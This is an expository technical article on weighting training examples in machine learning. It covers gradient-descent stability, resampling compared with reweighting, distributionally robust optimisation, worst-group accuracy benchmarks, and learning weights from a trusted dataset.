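An example's weight multiplies the curvature of its loss as well as the gradient. Changing the weights can therefore stop gradient descent from settling at a solution, even if that solution is still a minimum of the weighted loss.

### When gradient descent moves away from a minimum

Near a minimum, the slope of the loss is the curvature σ multiplied by the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − ησ. The distance shrinks if ησ is less than 2, but if ησ is more than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

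For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, giving the 10 a weight of 5 raises the curvature from 4 to 8, which lowers the limit on the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.25.

With many parameters, the condition applies in every direction, so the highest curvature, which researchers call the sharpness, sets the limit. A network that can fit all its data usually has many minima, and this condition suggests that gradient descent can settle only at minima with a sharpness below 2/η.

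With minibatches, the curvature c changes from step to step because each minibatch contains different examples. Suppose every example's gradient is zero at the minimum, as happens when a network fits all its data under squared loss. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηc)². The squared distance shrinks on average if

(1 − η × average of c)² + η² × variance of c < 1

Variation in the curvature therefore lowers the largest stable learning rate, even if the average curvature stays the same.

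### Reweighting against resampling

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, apply this condition to a model with one parameter and two groups of examples. Group A makes up 60% of the target population but only 10% of the sample. The loss has one minimum at θ = 1, where only group A's loss is curved, and another at θ = −1, where only group B's loss is curved. Both curvatures are 1. The minimum at θ = 1 is better because group A is the majority of the target population.

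With one example per step, the two methods behave differently near θ = 1:

- Resampling draws group A 60% of the time, and each of these steps multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η. Steps on group B don't change the distance, so the minimum is stable for learning rates up to 2.
- Reweighting draws group A only 10% of the time but multiplies its gradient by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Each of these steps multiplies the distance by 1 − 6η, so the minimum is stable only up to η = ⅓.

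If group A's loss has curvature σ instead of 1, the limits are 2/σ and 1/(3σ).

An and colleagues simulated both methods with a learning rate of 0.5. Reweighted training started at θ = 1.1 and ended at the worse minimum. At this learning rate, a reweighted step on group A multiplies θ − 1 by −2, so five such steps take θ from 1.1 to −2.2. Resampled training stayed near θ = 1 even though it started farther away, at θ = 2.

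Both methods have the same expected gradient, and near θ = 1 the average of θ − 1 shrinks by 30% per step under either one. But the average squared distance from θ = 1 grows by 30% per step under reweighting and falls by 45% under resampling. At the worse minimum, reweighting is the more stable method, with a learning-rate limit of 4.5 compared with 2 for resampling. Reweighting therefore makes it harder for the optimiser to stay at the better minimum and easier to stay at the worse one.

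The gap depends heavily on minibatch size. At θ = 1, with 10 independently drawn examples per step, the same condition gives limits of about 3.1 for resampling and 1.8 for reweighting. With 100 examples, the limits are 3.3 and 3.1.

The difference can remain even at a low learning rate. In a second example, the gradients do not shrink near the minima, so the random variation between steps persists. Near the better minimum, the variance of the gradient is about 3.2 under reweighting and 0.24 under resampling. With a learning rate of 0.12, reweighted training again left the better minimum and resampled training did not. But the expected time to leave grows exponentially as the learning rate falls, so a run with a much lower rate might never leave.

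### Does resampling work better in practice?

An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, averaging over 10 runs. One task was to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit, where "no" outnumbered "yes" by almost 8 to 1. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" above a random "no". This area was 0.928 with ordinary training, 0.931 with reweighting and 0.952 with resampling. When predicting house prices, resampling reduced the mean squared error by 23%, compared with 10–13% for reweighting.

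These results favour resampling but do not show that stability is the reason. Both experiments used Adam, whose steps do not follow the simple rule above, and the bank experiment used minibatches of 100, for which the two-group example predicts only a small gap.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence about variance in *Upsample or Upweight?*. They trained translation models on one language pair with tens of millions of sentences and another with 600,000. For English to Czech and Romanian, the variance of the gradient norm between minibatches was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling. The models also learned faster with resampling, but both methods eventually reached the same validation loss.

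Li and colleagues also state a theorem that reweighting never has a lower gradient variance than resampling. The theorem can hold only under some further condition, such as gradients of similar size in every group, because in the two-group example reweighting has the lower variance at the worse minimum.

### How a few examples can dominate the curvature

Examples can also limit the learning rate without having large weights. Suppose a model predicts θx, and 98 of its training examples have input 1 and correct answer 0. Two more have input 10 and correct answers 1 and −1. The best θ is 0, where the gradients of the last two examples are −10 and 10 and cancel. Under squared loss, each of these two examples has a curvature of 100, so together they contribute 200 of the total curvature of 298. This lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.020 to 0.0067.

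In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found groups like this in ordinary image data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and looked for the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the previous step. Many of these images formed pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels. In one pair, for example, one group showed planes against a blue sky and the other showed other objects against a blue sky.

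A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. The next step overcorrects. The losses of the two groups swing in opposite directions by growing amounts, but the average loss hardly changes at first because the groups are small. Eventually the swings grow large enough to make the average spike. The images in these groups also had much larger gradients and curvature than randomly chosen ones.

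Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this account by giving the network an image of a single sky-coloured block. As predicted, the probability the network assigned to the image being a plane began to swing back and forth, and the network gradually relied less on the colour. The evidence that these groups cause the spikes is weaker, because they selected the images in the groups for their large changes in loss, so some match between those changes and the spikes is expected.

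The groups also depend on the network. The same pattern appeared when a small network learned a smooth curve from evenly spaced points, none of which would normally count as an outlier, so we can't always identify such examples from the data alone.

### The edge of stability

In many networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The parameters swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, but training usually doesn't diverge. As the swings grow, variation in the curvature pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

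Training can still be at the edge of stability when sharpness is below 2/η. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network with weight decay and a learning rate of 0.02. The simple theory predicted that sharpness would level off at 99.98, but it levelled off at about 80 while the usual oscillations continued.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked which examples benefit from this regime. They trained a small network on 10,000 images of cars and trucks, using squared loss and a learning rate of 0.01, and tracked four groups of 50 images:

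- typical images close to the average of their class
- images near the boundary between the classes
- input-outliers, which were typical images shifted far away from the other class
- output-outliers, which were typical images with the wrong label.

When sharpness reached the stability limit of 2/η, which was 200, the researchers split the run into two copies. One continued unchanged, and the other trained at half the learning rate, which raised its stability limit to 400. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as learning rate times number of steps, and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

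The loss on both groups of outliers fell faster in the copy that stayed at the edge, while the loss on typical and boundary images fell faster in the other copy. Soon after training reached the edge, the sharpest direction accounted for 68% of the squared length of the gradient for input-outliers and 47% for output-outliers, but only 9% for boundary images and 2% for typical ones.

Two further tests help explain the result. When Kwag and colleagues moved each input-outlier the same distance in a random direction, the advantage largely disappeared, so the examples must be unusual and their gradients must also point the same way. With cross-entropy, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the gradients of correctly labelled images shrank as the network learned them.

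There is also some evidence for the effect in unaltered images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and how closely its gradient matched the sharpest direction was −0.11 before training reached the edge of stability and 0.39 at the edge. But on another image dataset, input-outliers gained from staying at the edge only when there were two or three classes. With five or ten classes, every group did better after the learning rate was halved.

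Kwag and colleagues did not vary the example weights. Giving a group of examples more weight increases its share of the curvature, so reweighting could change which examples benefit at the edge of stability, but this has not been tested.

### Loss spikes in language models

Large language models often have loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had about 20. Its developers restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The developers of another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

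Some loss spikes seem to happen because the curvature exceeds a stability limit. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so the relevant curvature is the curvature after rescaling. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that spikes in a 187-million-parameter language model began when this curvature, measured along the gradient, exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

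*COPUS* describes a related problem that occurs when the batch size and learning rate increase together. Adam's steps are briefly too large because its running average of squared gradients takes time to adjust. Suddenly raising the example weights could plausibly have the same effect, since it also makes the gradients larger.

The role of individual examples is less clear. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at deliberately high learning rates. Skipping the batches that triggered short spikes and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. They traced slower, permanent failures to rounding errors in the model's output layer, and more precise arithmetic in that layer prevented the failures. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical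 Space* (2025) reports that attempts to trace a chemistry model's spikes to particular training examples failed.

### Keeping weighted training stable

Lowering the learning rate leaves the weighted objective unchanged. In the two-group example, any rate below ⅓ makes the better minimum stable under reweighting. However, a lower rate slows training on every group, and the results of Kwag and colleagues suggest that it can slow learning on outliers more than on typical examples. This is a disadvantage if the outliers are rare but correctly labelled cases.

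Normalising the weights by dividing them all by the same number has the same effect on SGD as dividing the learning rate by that number. It has almost no effect on Adam, which adjusts for the overall size of the gradients. Normalising by the total weight in each minibatch changes the objective. With one example per minibatch, every weight becomes 1, which cancels the reweighting.

Capping the weights reduces the largest steps but introduces bias. In this example, with a learning rate of 0.5, the better minimum is stable only if group A's weight is below 4. At exactly 4, the two groups have equal total weight in the loss, so the two minima are equally good. Any cap low enough to stabilise the better minimum therefore gives the other minimum, at θ = −1, a lower weighted loss. An and colleagues did not test caps, so their experiments don't show how often this trade-off matters in practice.

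Resampling avoids large weights without changing the objective, but it repeats the same few examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, heavy resampling led to overfitting on the smaller language while the model was still improving on the larger one. They therefore resampled heavily for the first half of training and then returned to the natural proportions. Compared with using the natural proportions throughout, this raised translation scores by 3.1 BLEU points on languages with little data and lowered them by 0.2 on those with the most. (BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.)

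Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. In the two-group example with a learning rate of 0.5, clipping at 1 stops reweighted training from escaping when θ starts at 1.1, but θ then alternates between 0.8 and 1.3 instead of settling at 1. Clipping can also undo the effect of the weights. At θ = 2, group A's gradient is 1 before weighting and 6 after, and clipping reduces it back to 1.

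Rosenfeld and Risteski tested a form of clipping that gives a parameter a fixed step size whenever its gradient is above a threshold. They also changed how SGD averages recent gradients. With both changes, SGD matched Adam on image classifiers and in the early training of GPT-2. Because they made the changes together, we can't tell how much clipping contributed.

Developers of language models routinely clip gradients at a length of 1, but few gradients in a stable run are long enough to be clipped. Clipping took effect on 0.16% of steps after the initial phase of *OPEN-1B* (2026), and on about 1.5% and later 0.5% of steps in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Spikes still occurred late in the *K2-Horizon* run and were hard to predict from the gradient's length. When only one part of the network has a problem, clipping the whole gradient shortens the update to every part. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes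 a run in which 17 of 18 gradient spikes came from a single component, and the remedy was to use a separate threshold for each group of parameters. It also notes that clipping does not generally protect against wrong labels.

Giving outliers less weight addresses the curvature more directly. In the example with 100 training points, reducing the weights of the two outliers to 0.1 raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.0067 to 0.017. The best θ stays the same because the two outliers pull equally in opposite directions. Real outliers, however, often contain information that the other examples lack. When Chen and colleagues gave zero weight to as few as 0.2% of tokens, chosen for their high loss, the visible short spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well.

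## Training against the worst-case weights

Giving rare cases extra weight requires deciding in advance which cases need it and how much. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead sets the weights during training, by searching for parameters that keep the loss low even under the most damaging weights within a set limit.

### A game over the weights

We can describe DRO as a game with two players. One chooses the parameters θ to make the weighted average loss small. The other, the adversary, chooses the example weights to make it large:

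min over θ, max over allowed w: (w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ))/n

The weights can't be negative and must average 1, so the adversary can only move weight from some examples to others. Without a further limit, it would put all of the weight on the example with the highest loss. Three limits are common:

- Chi-square DRO limits the overall distance from equal weights. Half the average of (wᵢ − 1)² can be at most r.
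- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps every weight at 1/α. The adversary's best choice is to give this weight to the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest.
- Group DRO divides the data into known groups and lets the adversary choose only how much weight each group gets. Its best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss.

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.4. CVaR with α = ½ gives them weights of 0, 0, 2 and 2, for a weighted mean loss of 0.65. If the first and last examples form one group and the middle two another, group DRO gives weights of 2, 0, 0 and 2, for a weighted mean loss of 0.55.

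Minimizing CVaR doesn't require group labels. A group that makes up a fraction α of the data can't have a higher average loss than the worst fraction α of examples, so a low CVaR means a low average training loss for every group of at least that size. However, minimizing CVaR also limits the loss on sets of examples that don't correspond to any real group, which can make it overly conservative.

### The chi-square limit and the variance of the losses

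When r is small, the worst weighted loss in the chi-square case has a simple formula. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive it in three steps:

1. Write each weight as wᵢ = 1 + uᵢ. The weights average 1, so the uᵢ average 0, and the limit means that the average of uᵢ² is at most 2r.
2. The weighted loss is then the mean loss plus the average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − mean). Subtracting the mean here changes nothing, because the uᵢ average 0.
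3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √(2r) times the standard deviation of the losses. It reaches that value when each uᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − mean.

The result is

worst weighted loss = mean + √(2r × variance)

wᵢ = 1 + √(2r) × (ℓᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

In the example, the variance is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354. With r = 0.02, √(2r) is 0.2, so the weights are about 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 and 1.34, and the loss rises from 0.40 to about 0.47.

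The formula is exact as long as none of these weights is negative, which in the example holds until r reaches about 0.69. At r = 1, the formula would give the first example a weight of −0.2. Minimising the mean plus this penalty would then reward a higher loss on an example the model already handles well. DRO avoids this because the adversary can't use negative weights, which is why *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) says that DRO penalises only the downside risk. DRO is also easier to minimise, because the worst weighted loss is convex whenever the individual losses are, while the mean plus a variance penalty generally isn't.

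For small limits, the choice of distance matters little. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that most smooth measures of distance resemble the chi-square when the weights are nearly equal, so they often lead to the same kind of variance penalty. But fully protecting a rare group requires a large limit. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up 1% of the data requires r = 49.5, which is too large for the formula to apply.

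The formula measures how much reweighting can change the average training loss while the parameters stay fixed, not how far the model's outputs would move after retraining. For example, fitting θ to −1 and 1 with loss ½(θ − x)² gives their mean, θ = 0, where both numbers have a loss of ½. The losses have zero variance, so reweighting can't change their average at θ = 0. But retraining with a weight of 1.5 on the 1 and 0.5 on the −1 moves θ to 0.5.

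### How group DRO updates its weights

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the network and adjust the group weights at the same time. Let q_g be group g's share of the total weight. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the current average loss of each group.
2. Multiply each q_g by e^(ν × loss), where ν sets how fast the weights can change.
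3. Divide every q_g by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient descent step on the parameters, using the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With ν = 0.1, step 2 multiplies their shares by about 1.02 and 1.13, and after step 3 the shares are 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for 50 rounds, the second group would have more than 99% of the weight. But the extra weight normally lowers that group's loss, which slows the growth of its share.

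An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. They prove that, for convex losses, the gradual version approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Training with the gradual version takes less than 5% longer than SGD for the same number of epochs.

Group DRO can also favour solutions that don't minimise the weighted loss for any fixed weights. Suppose a network can end training with one of three pairs of losses on two groups: (0, 1), (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.6). The third pair has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any fixed weights that add up to 1, one of the first two pairs has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so the third never has the lowest. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example and show that this can't happen with convex losses. Their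 convergence guarantee doesn't cover the non-convex case.

### When the training losses are near zero

A weighted average can't exceed the largest loss in it, so if every training loss is below 0.001, even the worst weights keep the average below 0.001. Dividing the four losses in the earlier example by 1,000 leaves the chi-square weights unchanged, but they now raise the average loss only from 0.00040 to 0.00047. In group DRO, losses this small make e^(ν × loss) close to 1 for every group, so the group weights almost stop changing.

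Parameters that fit every training example are nearly optimal for both ordinary training and DRO. Zhai and colleagues' theorem on interpolating models also covers many forms of DRO. The network may still do badly on new examples from a rare group, but DRO can't correct this because its weights depend only on the training losses.

### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on two image datasets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the label. To make Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The CelebA task is again to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

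The table gives accuracy on test images from whichever group the network classified worst.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, all four networks fitted the training images almost perfectly. Group DRO was already 17 points better than the other method on Waterbirds, so the weights can still affect a network that fits its training images this closely. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly in this case, but that is true only for CelebA.

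The strong L2 penalty was 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It stopped the networks from fitting every image, so they had to trade some groups' accuracy against others'. On Waterbirds, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy, and helped only when combined with group DRO. Average test accuracy with group DRO remained high, at 96.6% on Waterbirds and 93.5% on CelebA.

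Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss before comparing groups, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, of 3,498 images. Combined with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only about one point.

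The early-stopping row understates how well ordinary training can do, because those runs used a small, fixed number of epochs. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method for worst-group accuracy, ordinary training reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Sampling every group equally often reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Equal sampling therefore achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training without an adversary.

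On MultiNLI, equal sampling did not improve accuracy on the worst group. In this dataset, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal sampling adjusts for group size but not for difficulty, and on this dataset it seemed to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others.

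### Balanced sampling and last-layer retraining

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* repeated the comparison with a broader search over training settings and averaged each result over five runs. It also included CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
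|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Sampling groups equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three methods that use group labels in training showed a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI, where group DRO again did much better. Cutting the groups to equal size was about seven times faster than group DRO.

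Ordinary training did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so much of group DRO's original advantage may have come from how they tuned the baseline. All of these results depend on using a validation set with group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point. Choosing them by average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for cutting groups to equal size.

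Later work also supports simple balancing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study of pretrained models, which found that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset could give a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one.

Another approach retrains only the network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the right features and still rely on spurious ones. Their ordinary Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

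They therefore discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's existing features, so training it takes minutes. Using validation images for this step worked significantly better than reusing training images. Worst-group accuracy, with the figures they quote for group DRO in parentheses, was 92.9% (91.4%) on Waterbirds, 88.3% (88.9%) on CelebA, 74.7% (77.7%) on MultiNLI and 70.1% (69.9%) on CivilComments. Retraining the last layer needs group labels only for the validation set, which the other methods already use for tuning.

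Retraining the last layer depends on the network having learned useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label in training, they could not recover the car-or-truck distinction well from the features. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tested the same weakness by removing the minority groups from the data used to learn the features, and accuracy fell for both last-layer methods it compared. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which included tests on medical data, found that retraining the last layer can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to misleading clues.

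Group labels may be less essential than these comparisons suggest. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses none in training or validation. It finds likely majority and minority groups by clustering, then trains a new classifier on balanced samples. It reports worst-group accuracy similar to or higher than that of group DRO and last-layer retraining.

Waterbirds and CelebA may be unusually favourable tests. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that group-based methods suit these datasets because the misleading feature is simple and its relation to the label changes sharply between groups. These conditions are less fully met when the differences between training and use are subtle and involve many features at once.

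### Rare examples and wrong labels

An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group or because its label is wrong. CVaR and chi-square DRO weight individual examples by their losses, so they can give mislabeled examples a lot of weight. Group DRO partly avoids this problem, since a few wrong labels have little effect on the average loss of a large group.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. On the original data, CVaR and chi-square DRO did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. The researchers then removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, that ordinary training fitted worst, and both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods unstable again but only slightly affected ordinary training.

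The flipped-label test is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The 1,000 examples they removed may have included unusual but correctly labelled people.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction ε of each minibatch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the example with four losses, discarding the 1.0 leaves 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and chi-square DRO with r = 0.02 then gives a worst weighted loss of about 0.22 instead of 0.47. This stops a mislabeled example from dominating training, but it can also remove the only example from a rare group, which DRO was supposed to protect.

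On CelebA, DORO raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR from 66.4% to 72.2%. Ordinary training reached 53.9%. For chi-square DRO, the increase from 67.8% to 68.3% was well within the margin of error. These accuracies were measured over 16 overlapping groups, so they aren't comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues. With α fixed at 0.2, discarding 0.5% of the examples worked best, and discarding too many lowered both average and worst-group accuracy.

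The best values of α were also much larger than theory suggests. CVaR and chi-square DRO did best with values such as 0.1 and 0.3, although the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. A weaker adversary therefore worked better than one strong enough to guarantee protection for that group.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO's algorithm because it has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean. Suppose that six of ten numbers are correct and equal 0, and the other four are wrong and equal 10. If the estimate starts at 10, discarding the four numbers with the highest losses removes four of the correct ones. The mean of the remaining six is about 6.7, which is closer to 10 than to 0, so the method keeps discarding correct numbers and the estimate stays near 6.7.

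Focal loss is a milder way to emphasise hard examples. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled category. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.01 for an easy example with p = 0.9, 0.49 for a harder one with p = 0.3, and 0.98 for one with p = 0.01, which may be mislabelled. The possibly mislabelled example gets only twice the multiplier of the harder one, whereas CVaR might give it a weight of 1/α and the harder one a weight of zero.

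Focal loss still gives the largest multipliers to the examples most likely to be mislabelled. It also falls off exponentially as the scores grow, at the same rate for every example. Focal loss therefore probably won't change where a linear classifier's boundary ends up after long training on separable data, by the earlier argument about maximum-margin boundaries.

### Worst-case weights for language models

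Pretraining doesn't bring a language model's losses close to zero, so the adversary still has differences in loss to exploit. But in text, a high loss can also mean that the next words were unpredictable. A random string of six digits has an average loss of at least ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, under any model, and giving such strings more weight won't lower that minimum.

DoReMi uses group DRO to choose the share of pretraining text that comes from each source, and corrects for unpredictable text by comparing two small models:

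1. Train a small reference model on the natural proportions.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, treating each source as a group. Replace the loss in the exponential update with the excess loss, which is how much higher the second model's loss is than the reference model's. If it is lower, the excess is zero.
3. Average the group weights over this second run, and use them as the proportions for training the large model.

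Suppose the second model has a loss of 4.0 on web pages and 2.5 on code, and the reference model has losses of 3.9 and 2.1. Weighting by raw loss would shift weight towards web pages. DoReMi uses the excess losses, 0.1 and 0.4, so it shifts weight towards code, where the reference model's loss shows more room to improve.

This protection may not carry over well to the large model. In Liang and colleagues' runs on 6 billion tokens, DoReMi's proportions slightly improved overall performance but made the model much worse at predicting code, the kind of decline a worst-case method is supposed to prevent. One possible reason is that DoReMi fixes the proportions before the main run, so it can't respond if the large model falls behind on code.

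Liang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on 6 billion tokens, and report that DoReMi, ODM and the natural proportions ranked in the same order as before. This supports the overall comparison, but a ranking by overall performance doesn't show whether the method protected every source.

Other methods for language models weight each example according to its loss. Liang and colleagues tested a version in which the weights change at every step after a warm-up period. They found a higher MMLU score in a short fine-tuning run, which is weak evidence about pretraining.

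In pretraining, high-loss text can include errors and random strings as well as rare facts. Giving all of it more weight would devote more training to text the model can't learn from. But discarding it can also do harm, as Chen and colleagues found when they gave zero weight to high-loss tokens. Telling useful text from noise takes information beyond the model's own loss, such as the reference model's loss that DoReMi uses.

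## Learning the weights from trusted data

We can't tell from the loss alone whether a badly fitted example is rare or mislabelled, but a small set of checked examples can help. A hospital might have 50,000 scans with labels of uncertain quality and 1,000 whose labels specialists have confirmed. It can then give more weight to whichever of the 50,000 scans help the network do well on the 1,000.

### The two-level problem

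Let F(θ) be the average loss on the trusted set. The task is to

choose w ≥ 0 to minimise F(θ\*(w)), where θ\*(w) minimises w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

The inner level is ordinary weighted training. The outer level evaluates the example weights by how well the resulting network does on the trusted data. In DRO, by contrast, an adversary chooses the weights to make the training loss high.

Ivanova and Ablin (2023) show in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* that, with unlimited data, importance weights solve this problem if the training data cover everything in the trusted distribution. The two-level approach could therefore find suitable weights without estimating probabilities. But solving the two-level problem directly takes a complete training run for every set of weights, so practical methods look ahead over only part of training.

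### Looking one step ahead

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, look ahead by a single step. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one minibatch from the training data and another from the trusted set.
2. Write down a trial update in which each training example has a temporary weight εᵢ: θ̂ = θ − η(ε₁∇ℓ₁ + … + εₙ∇ℓₙ).
3. Calculate the derivative of the trusted loss at θ̂ with respect to each εᵢ, with every εᵢ set to zero.
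4. Reverse the sign of each derivative and replace negative results with zero. An example now has a positive weight only if the trial update suggests that it would lower the trusted loss.
5. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If they are all zero, leave them at zero.
6. Return to θ and take the real step with these weights.

By the chain rule, the derivative in step 3 is −η∇F(θ)ᵀ∇ℓᵢ(θ). Each weight is therefore proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the trusted gradient, or zero if the dot product is negative.

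For example, suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with squared loss ½(prediction − y)² and starts at θ = (0, 0). The only trusted example has input (1, 1) and correct label 1, so its gradient is (−1, −1). The third training example below is labeled −1 but should be labeled 1.

| Input | Label | Gradient | Dot product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (−2, 0) | 2 | ⅔ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 | ⅓ |
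| (1, 2) | −1 | (1, 2) | −3 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.3, the weighted step takes θ to (0.4, 0.1), and the prediction for the trusted example rises from 0 to 0.5. With equal weights of ⅓, the step takes θ to (0.1, −0.1) and the prediction stays at 0, because the mislabelled example cancels the other two examples' effect on it. The first example gets twice the weight of the second only because its gradient is twice as long, since both gradients make the same angle with the trusted example's gradient.

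In a network that can fit all its data, a small positive weight can eventually have as much effect as a large one, so setting weights to exactly zero is important.

### Early results with wrong labels and rare classes

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after changing 40% of the training labels. In one version, the wrong labels were spread over all classes, and the trusted set had 1,000 images. In the other, all the wrong labels were a single "background" class, and the trusted set had 10 images per class. The table gives test accuracy.

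| Training | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-100, spread | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned on trusted images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

Random weights, which change at every step and use no trusted data, did almost as well as learned weights on CIFAR-10 when the label errors were spread across classes. Most of the improvement with these errors probably came from making it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels, rather than from identifying them. Learned weights had a much larger advantage over random ones when the mislabelled images were all given the same label. But even with those errors, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the trusted images reached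 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points below learned weights.

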